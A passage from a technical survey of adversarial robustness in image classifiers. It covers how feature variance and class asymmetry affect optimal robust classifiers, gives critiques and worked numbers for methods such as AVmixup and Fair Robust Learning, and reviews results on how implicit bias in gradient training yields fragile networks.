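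Under Dan and colleagues' formula for independent features and an ℓ∞ attacker, the optimal robust classifier ignores any feature whose gap is at most 2ε, as in their simulation with 50 features. It gives every other feature a weight proportional to (gap/2 − ε)/variance. At ε = 0.04, using feature 2 still reduces the error under attack from 2.7% to 1.5%. At ε = 0.05 or more, its optimal weight is zero, however low its variance.

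### When the training set understates the variance

Low variance can mislead a learner if it occurs only in the training set. Lee and colleagues argue that a small sample can make some non-robust features look robust, so that adversarial training relies on them too heavily. They call this adversarial feature overfitting.

In this model, one robust feature has a mean equal to the label y (+1 or −1) and a small standard deviation σ_A. Another d features have mean ηy, where η is below 1, and a larger standard deviation σ_B. In the training sample, c of these d features happen to look exactly like the robust one, so both their mean and their variance are misleading. If the attacker's budget exceeds η, the attacker can reverse the other d − c features. Adversarial training therefore gives those features zero weight and divides the weight among the features that look robust.

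Lee and colleagues then calculate which weights minimise the variance of the score on new data, giving equal weight to features that looked alike in training. Each of the other d − c features gets a weight of c/(cd + 2c + 1), not zero. They conclude that adversarial training overshoots the best robust solution.

This conclusion is doubtful, because the error depends on the average score as well as its variance. Consider 100 non-robust features, one of which looks robust in training, with η = 0.1, σ_A = 0.05, σ_B = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2:

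| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Lowest score variance | 0.9% | 95% |
| Robust feature only | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The weights with the lowest variance slightly improve clean accuracy but fail under attack, because 96% of the weight goes to features that the attacker can reverse. More generally, if a classifier is right more than half the time under attack, moving weight onto features with η below the budget increases its error under attack.

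In the model, a misleading training sample can reduce robustness. Relying equally on the robust feature and the one that only looked robust raises the error under attack from almost zero to 8.2%. Most of that increase comes from the second feature's misleading sample mean. If its true mean were y and only its sample variance were too low, the error under attack would be about 0.07%.

The proposed remedy, AVmixup, softens the training labels. For each training image x, the algorithm finds an adversarial perturbation δ, multiplies it by a factor γ, and trains on a random point between x and x + γδ. The label also changes along this line. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was 2, and the label went from 100% probability for the true class at x to 10% for each of the ten classes at x + 2δ. Halfway along, the true class had a probability of 55%. Lee and colleagues intended the softer labels to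 keep training from driving the weights of non-robust features to zero.

They compared AVmixup with ordinary adversarial training and with label smoothing, which gives the true class a fixed probability below 1. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. One was 20-step projected gradient descent, and the other was a Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a similar search with a different loss.

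| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, projected gradient descent | Robust accuracy, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.9% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing at 0.8 | 87.3% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AVmixup | 93.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 61.3% | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing at 0.8 | 62.1% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
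| CIFAR-100, AVmixup | 74.8% | 38.5% | 23.5% |

When each method is judged by its lower robust accuracy, AVmixup beats adversarial training by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, simple label smoothing withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack better than AVmixup did. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that AVmixup may protect mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

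To address this, they combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, a method that produces more varied perturbations by considering several images together. Under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, the combination reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.3% and 24.9% for Feature Scatter alone. However, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly higher under a one-step attack (78.9%) than on clean images (78.6%), which can be a sign that a network's gradients mislead the attacker. Lee and colleagues instead attribute it to how closely AVmixup fits the perturbed inputs it trains on.

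The results were also sensitive to the settings. With the same labels, reducing γ from 2 to 1 lowered AVmixup's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.2% to 7.4% under a 10-step attack. *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that adapting the official CIFAR-10 code did not reproduce the published CIFAR-100 results. There appears to be no published test of AVmixup against AutoAttack.

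### When adversarial training favours a misleading feature

The same balance between gap, variance and budget affects what adversarial training learns from spurious features, which predict the label in most but not all of the training data. In a standard example, most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs appear in front of water. A classifier that relies on the background fails when a waterbird appears on land.

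*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies this with two Gaussian features. The core feature always follows the label, while the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training data and opposes it in the rest. The paper measures how easily a feature separates the classes by μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where the feature's mean is either μ or −μ and its covariance is Σ. For a one-dimensional feature, this is the squared distance from the mean to zero, measured in standard deviations.

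Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the classifier does, so Wang and colleagues use a two-stage substitute. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every training input once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test both classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

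An ℓ2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes every feature by the same amount. The ℓ∞ attack therefore removes a larger fraction of a small mean than of a large one. Solving the two-stage model for four ℓ∞ cases shows the effect:

| Core feature: mean, standard deviation | Spurious feature: mean, standard deviation | Agreement ζ | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after perturbed training |
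|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 75% | 0.1 | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 95% | 0.1 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 95% | 0.1 | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.01 | 95% | 0.04 | 94.7% | 97.5% |

The first three cases match the pattern Wang and colleagues report. Perturbed training helps slightly when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when the core feature is easier to separate. It hurts when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. They found no consistent gains with ℓ2 perturbations.

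The fourth case uses the features from the earlier example, with feature 2 as the spurious one. Feature 2 separates its two values far better than the core feature does, scoring 25 to the core feature's 4, so the pattern predicts that accuracy will fall. Accuracy rises instead, because the attack removes 80% of the spurious feature's mean but only 4% of the core feature's. The published figures do not include such cases because they fix every variance at 1. With equal variances, a feature can separate its values better only if its mean is larger, which also makes it harder to attack.

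Wang and colleagues also ran standard adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step, and found the same pattern as in the two-stage version. All their experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, partly because the separability of real image features is hard to measure.

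## What happens when the classes have unequal variance

The low-variance features in the previous section had the same variance in both classes. If a feature varies much less in one class than in the other, the Bayes-optimal classifier can be fragile even when the class means are far apart compared with the attacker's budget. Richardson and Weiss proved theorems for both cases, assuming equally common classes and measuring changes in the ℓ2 norm. In their theorems, d is a distance, not the number of features.

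### When the spreads match

The simplest theorem covers two spherical Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart. If σ is much smaller than d, the Bayes-optimal classifier withstands any change smaller than d/2 on almost every input. Each class mean is d/2 from the boundary, as in the previous section, and nearly every input lies close to its own class mean along the line through the two means. For example, if d = 10 and σ = 0.5, 99.9% of inputs are at least 3.4 from the boundary.

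Images of one kind of object do not form a single round cluster, so the second theorem uses a more realistic model, a mixture of factor analysers. Each component of the mixture generates an input as

x = μ + Az + η,

where z is a short list of standard Gaussian numbers, A is a matrix that turns them into changes to the image, and η is independent noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. The inputs from one component therefore lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface, and many components together can approximate a curved one.

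The theorem requires σ to be the same in every component and the matrices to have the same singular values, which means they stretch z by the same amounts. Let d be the smallest distance between a surface of one class and a surface of the other. As σ approaches zero, the Bayes-optimal classifier withstands any change smaller than d/2 on almost every input. The proof also assumes that the components within a class are well separated, and that a change smaller than d/2 does not alter which of them fits an input best.

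When σ is small, the logarithm of a component's density depends almost entirely on −D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance from the input to the component's surface. The classifier therefore picks the class with the nearest surface. An input starts almost on its own class's surface and at least d from the other class's. Moving the input by s changes each distance by at most s, so the other class's surface cannot become the nearer one until s reaches d/2.

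Both classes have a guarantee of d/2 only if their noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂, are equal. The classifier compares D₁/σ₁ with D₂/σ₂, so the boundary lies a fraction σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) of the way from the first surface to the second. If σ₂ is three times σ₁, the guarantee for the first class falls from d/2 to d/4. The classes can have equal σ without having the same covariance, because their surfaces may point in different directions. Xiong and colleagues describe symmetric datasets as those whose classes have the same variance, which doesn't distinguish equal σ from equal covariance.

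### When one class is much tighter

In the third result, one class is Gaussian with a very small standard deviation σ₁ in some direction, while the other class varies in every direction. As σ₁ approaches zero, almost every input in the tight class becomes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

When an input from the tight class moves along that direction and everything else stays fixed, the tight class's density drops sharply after a few multiples of σ₁, but the wide class's density barely changes. The wide class therefore soon becomes more probable, and the classifier switches its prediction. Richardson and Weiss prove this by writing the boundary as a quadratic equation in the input's position along the direction and showing that both solutions converge to the tight class's mean.

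The result extends to Gaussian mixtures in which every component of one class has a much wider counterpart in the other. The theorem states that almost any point is then close to the boundary, but the argument applies only to inputs from the tight components. Many inputs from the wide class can still be far from the boundary.

The same thing can happen without Gaussians. Suppose every feature takes one of a fixed number of levels, one feature almost always has the same level in class 1, and every combination of levels has nonzero probability in class 2. Then almost every input in class 1 is one level away from the boundary. For example, a pixel might always be black in class 1 but take any of 256 brightness levels in class 2. Brightening it by one level makes the image impossible in class 1, so the Bayes-optimal classifier switches to class 2 whatever the values of the other pixels. If the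 feature has only two levels, one level is its full range, so the theorem does not imply that binarised digits are vulnerable to small ℓ∞ changes.

### Fragility and the cost of removing it

A one-dimensional example shows how close the boundary comes and how much accuracy a robust classifier must give up. Let the tight class have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the wide class a standard deviation of 1, with both means at zero. The densities are equal where

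x² (1/0.01² − 1/1²) = 2 ln(1/0.01),

so the Bayes-optimal classifier answers "tight" when |x| < 0.030. It mislabels 0.2% of the tight class and 2.4% of the wide class. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push every input in the tight class across the boundary.

Frank's formula for Gaussians with equal means gives the optimal robust classifier. Its boundary b satisfies

(b − ε)²/s² − (b + ε)²/w² = 2 ln(w/s),

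where s and w are the standard deviations of the tight and wide classes. With s = 0.01 and w = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Budget ε | Optimal robust boundary | Its clean error | Its error under attack | Bayes-optimal classifier's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 5.2% | 9.2% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.532 | 20% | 35% | 70% |

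The robust classifier must assign a larger region to the low-variance class to protect it, and that region includes many inputs from the high-variance class. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the robust classifier's error on clean inputs is four times that of the standard classifier.

If the wide class's mean moves to 10, the optimal boundary between the means is still only about 0.10 from the tight class's mean, because that point is roughly ten standard deviations from each mean. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can again cause the classifier to mislabel the entire tight class, for an overall error of 50%.

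This time, removing the fragility barely reduces accuracy. A boundary at the midpoint, x = 5, misclassifies only about 3 in ten million inputs from the wide class and practically none from the tight class. Under the same attack, its error is below one in a million. The accuracy lost by replacing a fragile Bayes-optimal classifier therefore depends on how many inputs from the wide class lie between the old and new boundaries.

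### Where dimension comes back in

None of these theorems depends on the number of features. Richardson and Weiss illustrate this with two classes, each consisting of noisy copies of one face, with 49,152 pixel values per image. Fooling the Bayes-optimal classifier on these images requires a change large enough for a person to notice.

The number of features can still matter, for example through the choice of norm. With 49,152 features, an ℓ2 guarantee of d/2 = 3 covers ℓ∞ budgets only up to about 3.5/255.

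The other arises because the theorems on mixtures and tight classes describe the limit as σ approaches zero. At a fixed σ, robustness depends on whether the variances differ in one feature or in all of them. Suppose the two classes have equal means and 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the tight class and 1 in the wide class. Nearly every tight input is then about 1 from the shared mean, nearly every wide input is about 100 from it, and the optimal boundary has a radius of 3.0. An attacker must move a tight input by about 2, compared with 0.03 when there is only one feature. A boundary at radius 50 would make both classes far more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. The large loss of accuracy in the table above occurs because the classes overlap heavily in their only feature.

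### Faces with and without an asymmetry

To test the theorems on realistic images, Richardson and Weiss built 15 two-class datasets with known distributions. Twelve use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", and three use pairs of MNIST digits. They fitted a separate mixture of factor analysers to the real images in each class, then sampled new images from the mixtures. The samples look like slightly blurred faces and digits. The Bayes-optimal classifier for the mixtures was close to 100% accurate on every dataset.

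Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every component has a noise σ of 0.01. The asymmetric version adds one outlier component to each class, with a σ of 0.5 in every feature. Each outlier component's mean is the average image of the whole dataset, shifted slightly in opposite directions for the two classes.

They then attacked the Bayes-optimal classifiers by following the gradient of the log density until the answer changed. The attacker had no budget, so the result is the average ℓ2 size of the successful changes:

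| Task | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling or not | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

On faces, Richardson and Weiss could barely see changes with an average size below 1.5, while changes of around 3 visibly altered the face. An attack on the symmetric male/female classifier makes a male face look more female, but an attack on the asymmetric one leaves the face looking the same. The sizes also agree with the d/2 guarantee. In the symmetric dataset, the average distance from an image to the nearest surface of the other class is 6.2, and half of that is 3.1. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar results in the experiments that Richardson and Weiss repeated with it.

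The experiment shows that adding an asymmetry can make an optimal classifier fragile on realistic images, but not that real faces have such an asymmetry, because the outlier components are artificial and produce very noisy images. The symmetric datasets appear to resemble real photographs fairly well, since networks trained on them were on average only five percentage points less accurate on real test photographs than networks trained on real ones. This is weak evidence about the variances in real data, because a network can learn to recognise a smile from images with the wrong noise levels. Networks trained on the symmetric datasets were fragile even though the optimal classifier was not.

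### How the robust boundary moves as the budget grows

Frank's formula also shows how far the optimal robust boundary moves when two Gaussian classes have the same mean but different standard deviations, w for the wider class and s for the narrower. For a small attack budget ε, the boundary moves outwards by about ε(w² + s²)/(w² − s²). For a large budget, each further increase in ε moves it by (w + s)/(w − s) times that increase. When one class is 100 times wider than the other, both factors are close to 1. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, they are 1.7 and 3, so the boundary moves much farther than the attacker can move a point.

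In Frank's other examples, some optimal robust boundary stays within ε of the Bayes-optimal one as long as the classifier still uses both labels. She proves that this limits the loss of clean accuracy. If both classifiers predict + on M intervals, every endpoint moves by at most ε, and neither weighted density exceeds K, then the clean error rises by at most 4εMK. For two equally common Gaussians, K is about 0.2 divided by the smaller standard deviation, so the bound is useful only when ε is small compared with that standard deviation.

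The optimal robust classifier can also change abruptly. In one example, a narrow class is uniformly distributed between −1/4 and 1/4 and makes up 10% of the data, while a wide class fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no errors. As the budget ε grows to 1/8, the optimal robust classifier shrinks the narrow class's region by ε on each side, and its clean error rises to 5%. Beyond that budget, it is optimal to predict the wide class everywhere, which raises the clean error to 10%.

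This jump is partly avoidable. At budgets just above 1/8, a classifier can label points near the centre "narrow" without increasing its error under attack, which keeps the clean error near 5%. Frank puts the difference in clean error at close to 20 percentage points, but it cannot exceed 10 points because the narrow class makes up only 10% of the data. So two classifiers can be equally robust even though one is more accurate on clean data.

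Such jumps can also occur when the variances are equal. Frank also considers two classes on the interval from −1 to 1, one twice as common as the other, whose densities slope in opposite directions. The densities are mirror images, so their variances match. As the budget grows to about 0.22, the clean error of the optimal robust classifier rises only from 22.2% to 22.4%. It then jumps to 33.3%, when always predicting the more common class becomes optimal.

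The Bayes-optimal and optimal robust classifiers also differ when Gaussian classes have equal variances but unequal frequencies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for both boundaries when the covariance is spherical. With a standard deviation of 1 and means at ±m, the Bayes-optimal boundary is at q/(2m) and the optimal robust boundary is at q/(2(m − ε)), where q is the log of the ratio of the class frequencies.

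Suppose m = 2 and one class makes up 10% of the data. A budget of 1 moves the boundary further toward the rare class, from 0.55 to 1.10. The overall clean error rises only from 1.2% to 1.9%, but the rare class's rises from 7% to 18%. *A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) cites a 2023 analysis which found that, for Gaussian classes of this kind, accuracy and robustness conflict more as the class frequencies become more unequal.

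### Which class loses accuracy

Overall error can hide large differences in error between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training creates such differences even when every class has the same number of images. They explain this using two equally common classes, each a spherical Gaussian, with opposite means and standard deviations in the ratio K to 1.

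The analysis covers only linear classifiers. The most accurate and the most robust of these both give every feature the same weight, so they differ only in where they place the boundary. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature's mean towards zero by ε, so the robust boundary is the one that would be optimal if each mean were ε closer to zero.

On clean data, the best boundary lies nearer the tight class than the wide class, because the wide class's points are more spread out. As the means move closer together, this offset shrinks and the boundary moves towards the wide class. This lowers clean accuracy on the wide class and raises it on the tight class.

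Xu and colleagues illustrate this with means at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give these errors:

| Linear classifier | Tight class, clean | Wide class, clean | Tight class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Most robust | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The average clean error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates grows from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The example also connects this result to Richardson and Weiss's. Under attack, the most accurate classifier does worse on the tight class because the boundary lies close to it. Adversarial training protects that class by moving the boundary away from it, which causes more errors on the wide class.

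In this model the tight class's clean error falls, but on real images adversarial training usually raises the clean error of every class. Xu and colleagues therefore add many features whose means are smaller than the budget. The robust classifier has to ignore these features, which raises the clean error of both classes. They prove that the increase is larger for the wide class.

### Cats and cars

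To measure the effect on photographs, Xu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After standard training, every class had an error of 100% under attack. The other results for six of the ten classes were as follows:

| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
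|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The gap in clean error between cats and automobiles rose from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found similar disparities when they used a larger network, ℓ2 attacks, randomised smoothing or the SVHN dataset of house numbers.

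Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts the classes that are already hard to classify. This fits cats and dogs, but not every class. Deer and horses had similar errors after standard training, yet adversarial training raised the clean error by nearly 15 points for deer and by less than 5 for horses. Xu and colleagues also did not measure whether cats vary more than automobiles in any relevant sense, so unequal variance remains a possible but untested explanation for the gap on photographs.

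Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, checks each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class does much worse than average, the algorithm gives that class's errors more weight, trains the class with a larger perturbation budget, or does both. Doing both lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%, but raised the average error on clean images from 15.5% to 17.0%.

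When Xu and colleagues increased only the weight on successful attacks against deer, fewer attacks succeeded, but the network misclassified more unaltered deer. Training on deer with a larger budget also reduced the number of successful attacks, without increasing those errors.

*Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (2024) instead trains on weighted averages of two images from the same class. The paper proves that this narrows the gap for linear classifiers on two Gaussians with unequal variances. An equal average of two independent inputs from a class has the same mean but half the variance. The classes therefore overlap less in the training data, and the boundary stays closer to the class with the smaller variance. In the example above, this would reduce the gap in clean error after adversarial training from 1.0 to about 0.75 percentage points.

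### Class gaps in newer models

The disparity has persisted in later work. *FERD* (2025) addresses it in robustness distillation, where a network learns from an already robust network, in this case without the original training data. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also uses distillation, and adjusts how confident the training labels are for each class to make the errors more equal.

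In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 published CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. They scored each class by how much more confident the network is in the correct answer than in the next most likely one. Under the method's assumptions, a class's score is a lower bound on the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the network.

Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 networks and dogs in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten. Since the networks used many different training methods, Shah and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the data. They attribute it to cats and dogs looking alike while vehicles are distinctive, which concerns the distance between classes more than their variances. DAFA, an earlier method described in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training*, also adjusts each class's training to trade robustness between similar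 classes.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. This is true of absolute gaps, but relative gaps are smaller in more robust networks. In the network with the highest overall score, 0.526, the strongest class scores 0.654 and the weakest 0.335, a ratio of about 2. In the network with the lowest overall score, 0.086, the values are 0.166 and 0.039, a ratio of about 4. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, is also lower in the first network (0.105) than in the second (0.218).

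The scores depend on a network's confidence as well as its robustness to attacks. Two of the networks have similar robust accuracies (74.5% and 72.9%) on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, but their scores are 0.111 and 0.488. Comparing classes within one network is therefore more informative than comparing gaps across networks.

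## When a robust classifier exists but training does not find it

Richardson and Weiss used their 15 symmetric datasets of faces and digits to test whether training finds a robust classifier when one exists. The Bayes-optimal classifier is accurate and robust on these datasets, so if a trained network is fragile, the data distribution is not the cause.

### Three classifiers trained on the same images

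For each dataset, they trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and two support vector machines. One support vector machine was linear. The other used a radial-basis kernel, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1, and training determines the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each image's influence fades with its distance from x, and γ controls how quickly.

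The convolutional networks were 98% to 100% accurate on clean images but fragile on all 15 datasets. The linear machines were even more fragile, while the radial-basis machines were robust. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the successful changes on five of the datasets:

| Task | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial-basis machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
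| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On faces, the changes that fooled the networks were almost invisible. The networks came closer to the optimum on digits.

The radial-basis machines probably do well because they resemble the optimal classifier, which picks the class whose surface is nearest to the input. Both depend on distances, so a small change to the input has a limited effect. When γ is too small, the influence of each training image fades so slowly with distance that the machine behaves like a linear one. Richardson and Weiss therefore chose the highest γ that kept clean accuracy high.

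Their robustness still came with some loss of clean accuracy, which averaged 96.0% for the radial-basis machines and 99.7% for the networks, with a low of 86% on the brown-hair task. The optimal classifier is robust on these datasets without losing accuracy, but neither method found it.

The comparison of attack sizes is also imperfect. Richardson and Weiss used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the networks but a simpler gradient attack on the support vector machines. This could make the support vector machines look more robust than they are, although the two attacks gave similar results where both were tried. The simpler attack also failed on some inputs, including 8% of those in the male/female task for the radial-basis machine, and the averages exclude these failures.

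### More data, larger networks and adversarial training

A shortage of samples does not seem to explain the fragile networks. Robust accuracy can require more samples than clean accuracy, but robustness did not improve significantly as Richardson and Weiss increased the number of training images to one million. The radial-basis machines trained on the same data as the networks also became robust, so the data contained enough information. Increasing the number of filters in the first layer from 4 to 32 did not help, and neither did adding layers, up to a depth of about 20.

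They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its output changes under attack. A parameter β controls the strength of the penalty. Only one of the settings they tried produced a robust network, and its clean accuracy was significantly lower than that of the optimal classifier or the radial-basis machines. They plot the loss of accuracy but do not state its size.

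These experiments show that several standard ways of training a convolutional network fail to find a robust classifier that exists. They do not show that every method would fail, and the only defence tested was TRADES, published in 2019.

### Real faces and photographs

The pattern was the same on five tasks using real CelebA photographs. The convolutional networks and linear machines were fragile, while fooling the radial-basis machines required visible changes to the images. Clean accuracy averaged 92.5% for the networks and 89.9% for the radial-basis machines.

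Richardson and Weiss then trained classifiers on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer. The radial-basis machines were again the most robust, but their clean accuracy was on average seven percentage points lower than the networks'. This gap could reflect a real conflict between accuracy and robustness in the photographs, or it could reflect poor settings, since they made only a minimal search for good ones. Low accuracy alone does not make a classifier robust, as the linear machines were 25 points less accurate than the radial-basis machines and were also the most fragile.

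The results on real images are weaker evidence of a training failure because the optimal classifier is unknown.

### How gradient training can lead to a fragile network

A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and the training method determines which solution the network reaches. The method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this bias can lead to classifiers that are accurate but not robust.

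In this model, the data form k spherical Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, so any two of them are about √(2d) apart. The standard deviation σ of each feature is at most 1, and the number of clusters cannot be too large.

The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron adds a constant, called its bias, to a weighted sum of the inputs. It then applies the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and its sign gives the class.

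A robust network of this kind is easy to construct, using one neuron for each cluster. If μⱼ is the mean of cluster j, its neuron computes

ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2),

and the network adds this output for clusters in the + class and subtracts it for clusters in the − class. At the mean of its own cluster, the neuron outputs 2. The bias of −2 keeps it at zero on inputs from other clusters. Almost every input then needs an ℓ2 change larger than √d/8 to alter the answer, which is the best possible result apart from the constant.

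Training leads elsewhere. Frei and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the network's parameters θ approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input,

where N(x) is the network's score. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every such solution classifies new inputs accurately if there are at least k(ln d)² training samples. For 10,000 features, that is about 85 samples per cluster.

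They also prove that all these solutions are fragile. If each class contains at least a fixed share of the clusters, an ℓ2 change of order √(d/k) can alter the answer on nearly every input. An attacker can use the same change for every input in one class and its negative for the other, and it works against every network that training might converge to. The result holds for any number of neurons. It also holds for very large training sets, which fits Richardson and Weiss's finding that a million images did not help.

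This happens because the first-order conditions make each neuron's weights a combination of the training inputs that activate it. Frei and colleagues show that the neurons that raise the score must together respond to every + cluster, and the neurons that lower it must together respond to every − cluster. An attacker can therefore make a small change in the direction of every cluster at once, and the effects on the score add up.

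Suppose a dataset has 100 orthogonal clusters, 50 in each class, and is scaled and rotated so that the mean of cluster j has a 1 in feature j and zeros elsewhere. A classifier that adds the 50 features belonging to the + clusters and subtracts the other 50 gives the mean of a + cluster a score of 1. An attacker can reduce that score to zero by lowering each + feature by 0.01 and raising each − feature by 0.01. The ℓ2 size of this change is only 0.1, although the cluster means are 1.41 apart.

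No linear classifier, even one with the widest possible margin, can do better on these 100 cluster means. This may help explain why the linear support vector machines were so fragile. By contrast, a classifier that picks the nearest cluster withstands changes of up to 0.71, half the distance between two clusters. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, giving each input the label of its nearest training example is accurate and robust.

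### How the activation function changes the outcome

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, describe what the neurons learn and how to change it. They use nearly the same data, with K orthogonal cluster means of length 1 and a small variance within each cluster. A neuron with weights w outputs

[ReLU(w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron without a bias. For an input x of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w, so the neuron responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

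In one classifier, the neurons point towards the average of the cluster means in each class, as in the example with 100 clusters. It fails under changes slightly larger than 1/√K. In the other, each neuron points towards one cluster mean and p is at least 2. This classifier withstands changes of almost √2/2, or about 0.71, however many clusters there are. Both results require many features or tight clusters.

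The power p matters because it suppresses small responses. At p = 3, the example's attack that changes every feature by 0.01 reduces the second classifier's score only from 1 to 0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³, or 0.97. At p = 1, giving each cluster its own neuron is not enough, because the 50 weak responses from the wrong class add up, and an attacker could reduce the score to zero with a change of 0.14. Frei and colleagues' robust network avoids this problem with its negative biases.

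The power p also changes which classifier training finds. When training starts from very small weights, the neurons first change direction and only later grow. Early on, each cluster that activates a neuron attracts it if the cluster belongs to the neuron's own class and repels it otherwise. The strength of this effect is proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between the cluster and the neuron.

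Suppose a neuron's cosines with two clusters of its own class are 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 2 to 1. At p = 1, both clusters pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. At p = 2, the pulls are also in the ratio 2 to 1, so the balance between the clusters stays the same. At p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or 4 to 1, so the neuron turns further towards the nearer cluster.

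Min and Vidal proved part of this account for a simplified training set containing only the cluster means. They conjectured that full training leads to the averaging classifier at p = 1 and to the cluster-by-cluster classifier at p = 3 or slightly above. In a simulation with 1,000 features and ten clusters, networks with 2,000 neurons behaved as predicted.

Later work proved both halves of the conjecture under specific conditions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent from small initial weights makes ReLU networks average the clusters. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that training with p above 2 leads to a nearly optimal robust classifier without adversarial examples. Their proof assumes tight clusters, small initial weights balanced between the layers, and a squared-error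 loss. They also show that the Bayes-optimal classifier on this data is nearly as robust as any classifier can be, so training an ordinary ReLU network on it fails to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even though one exists.

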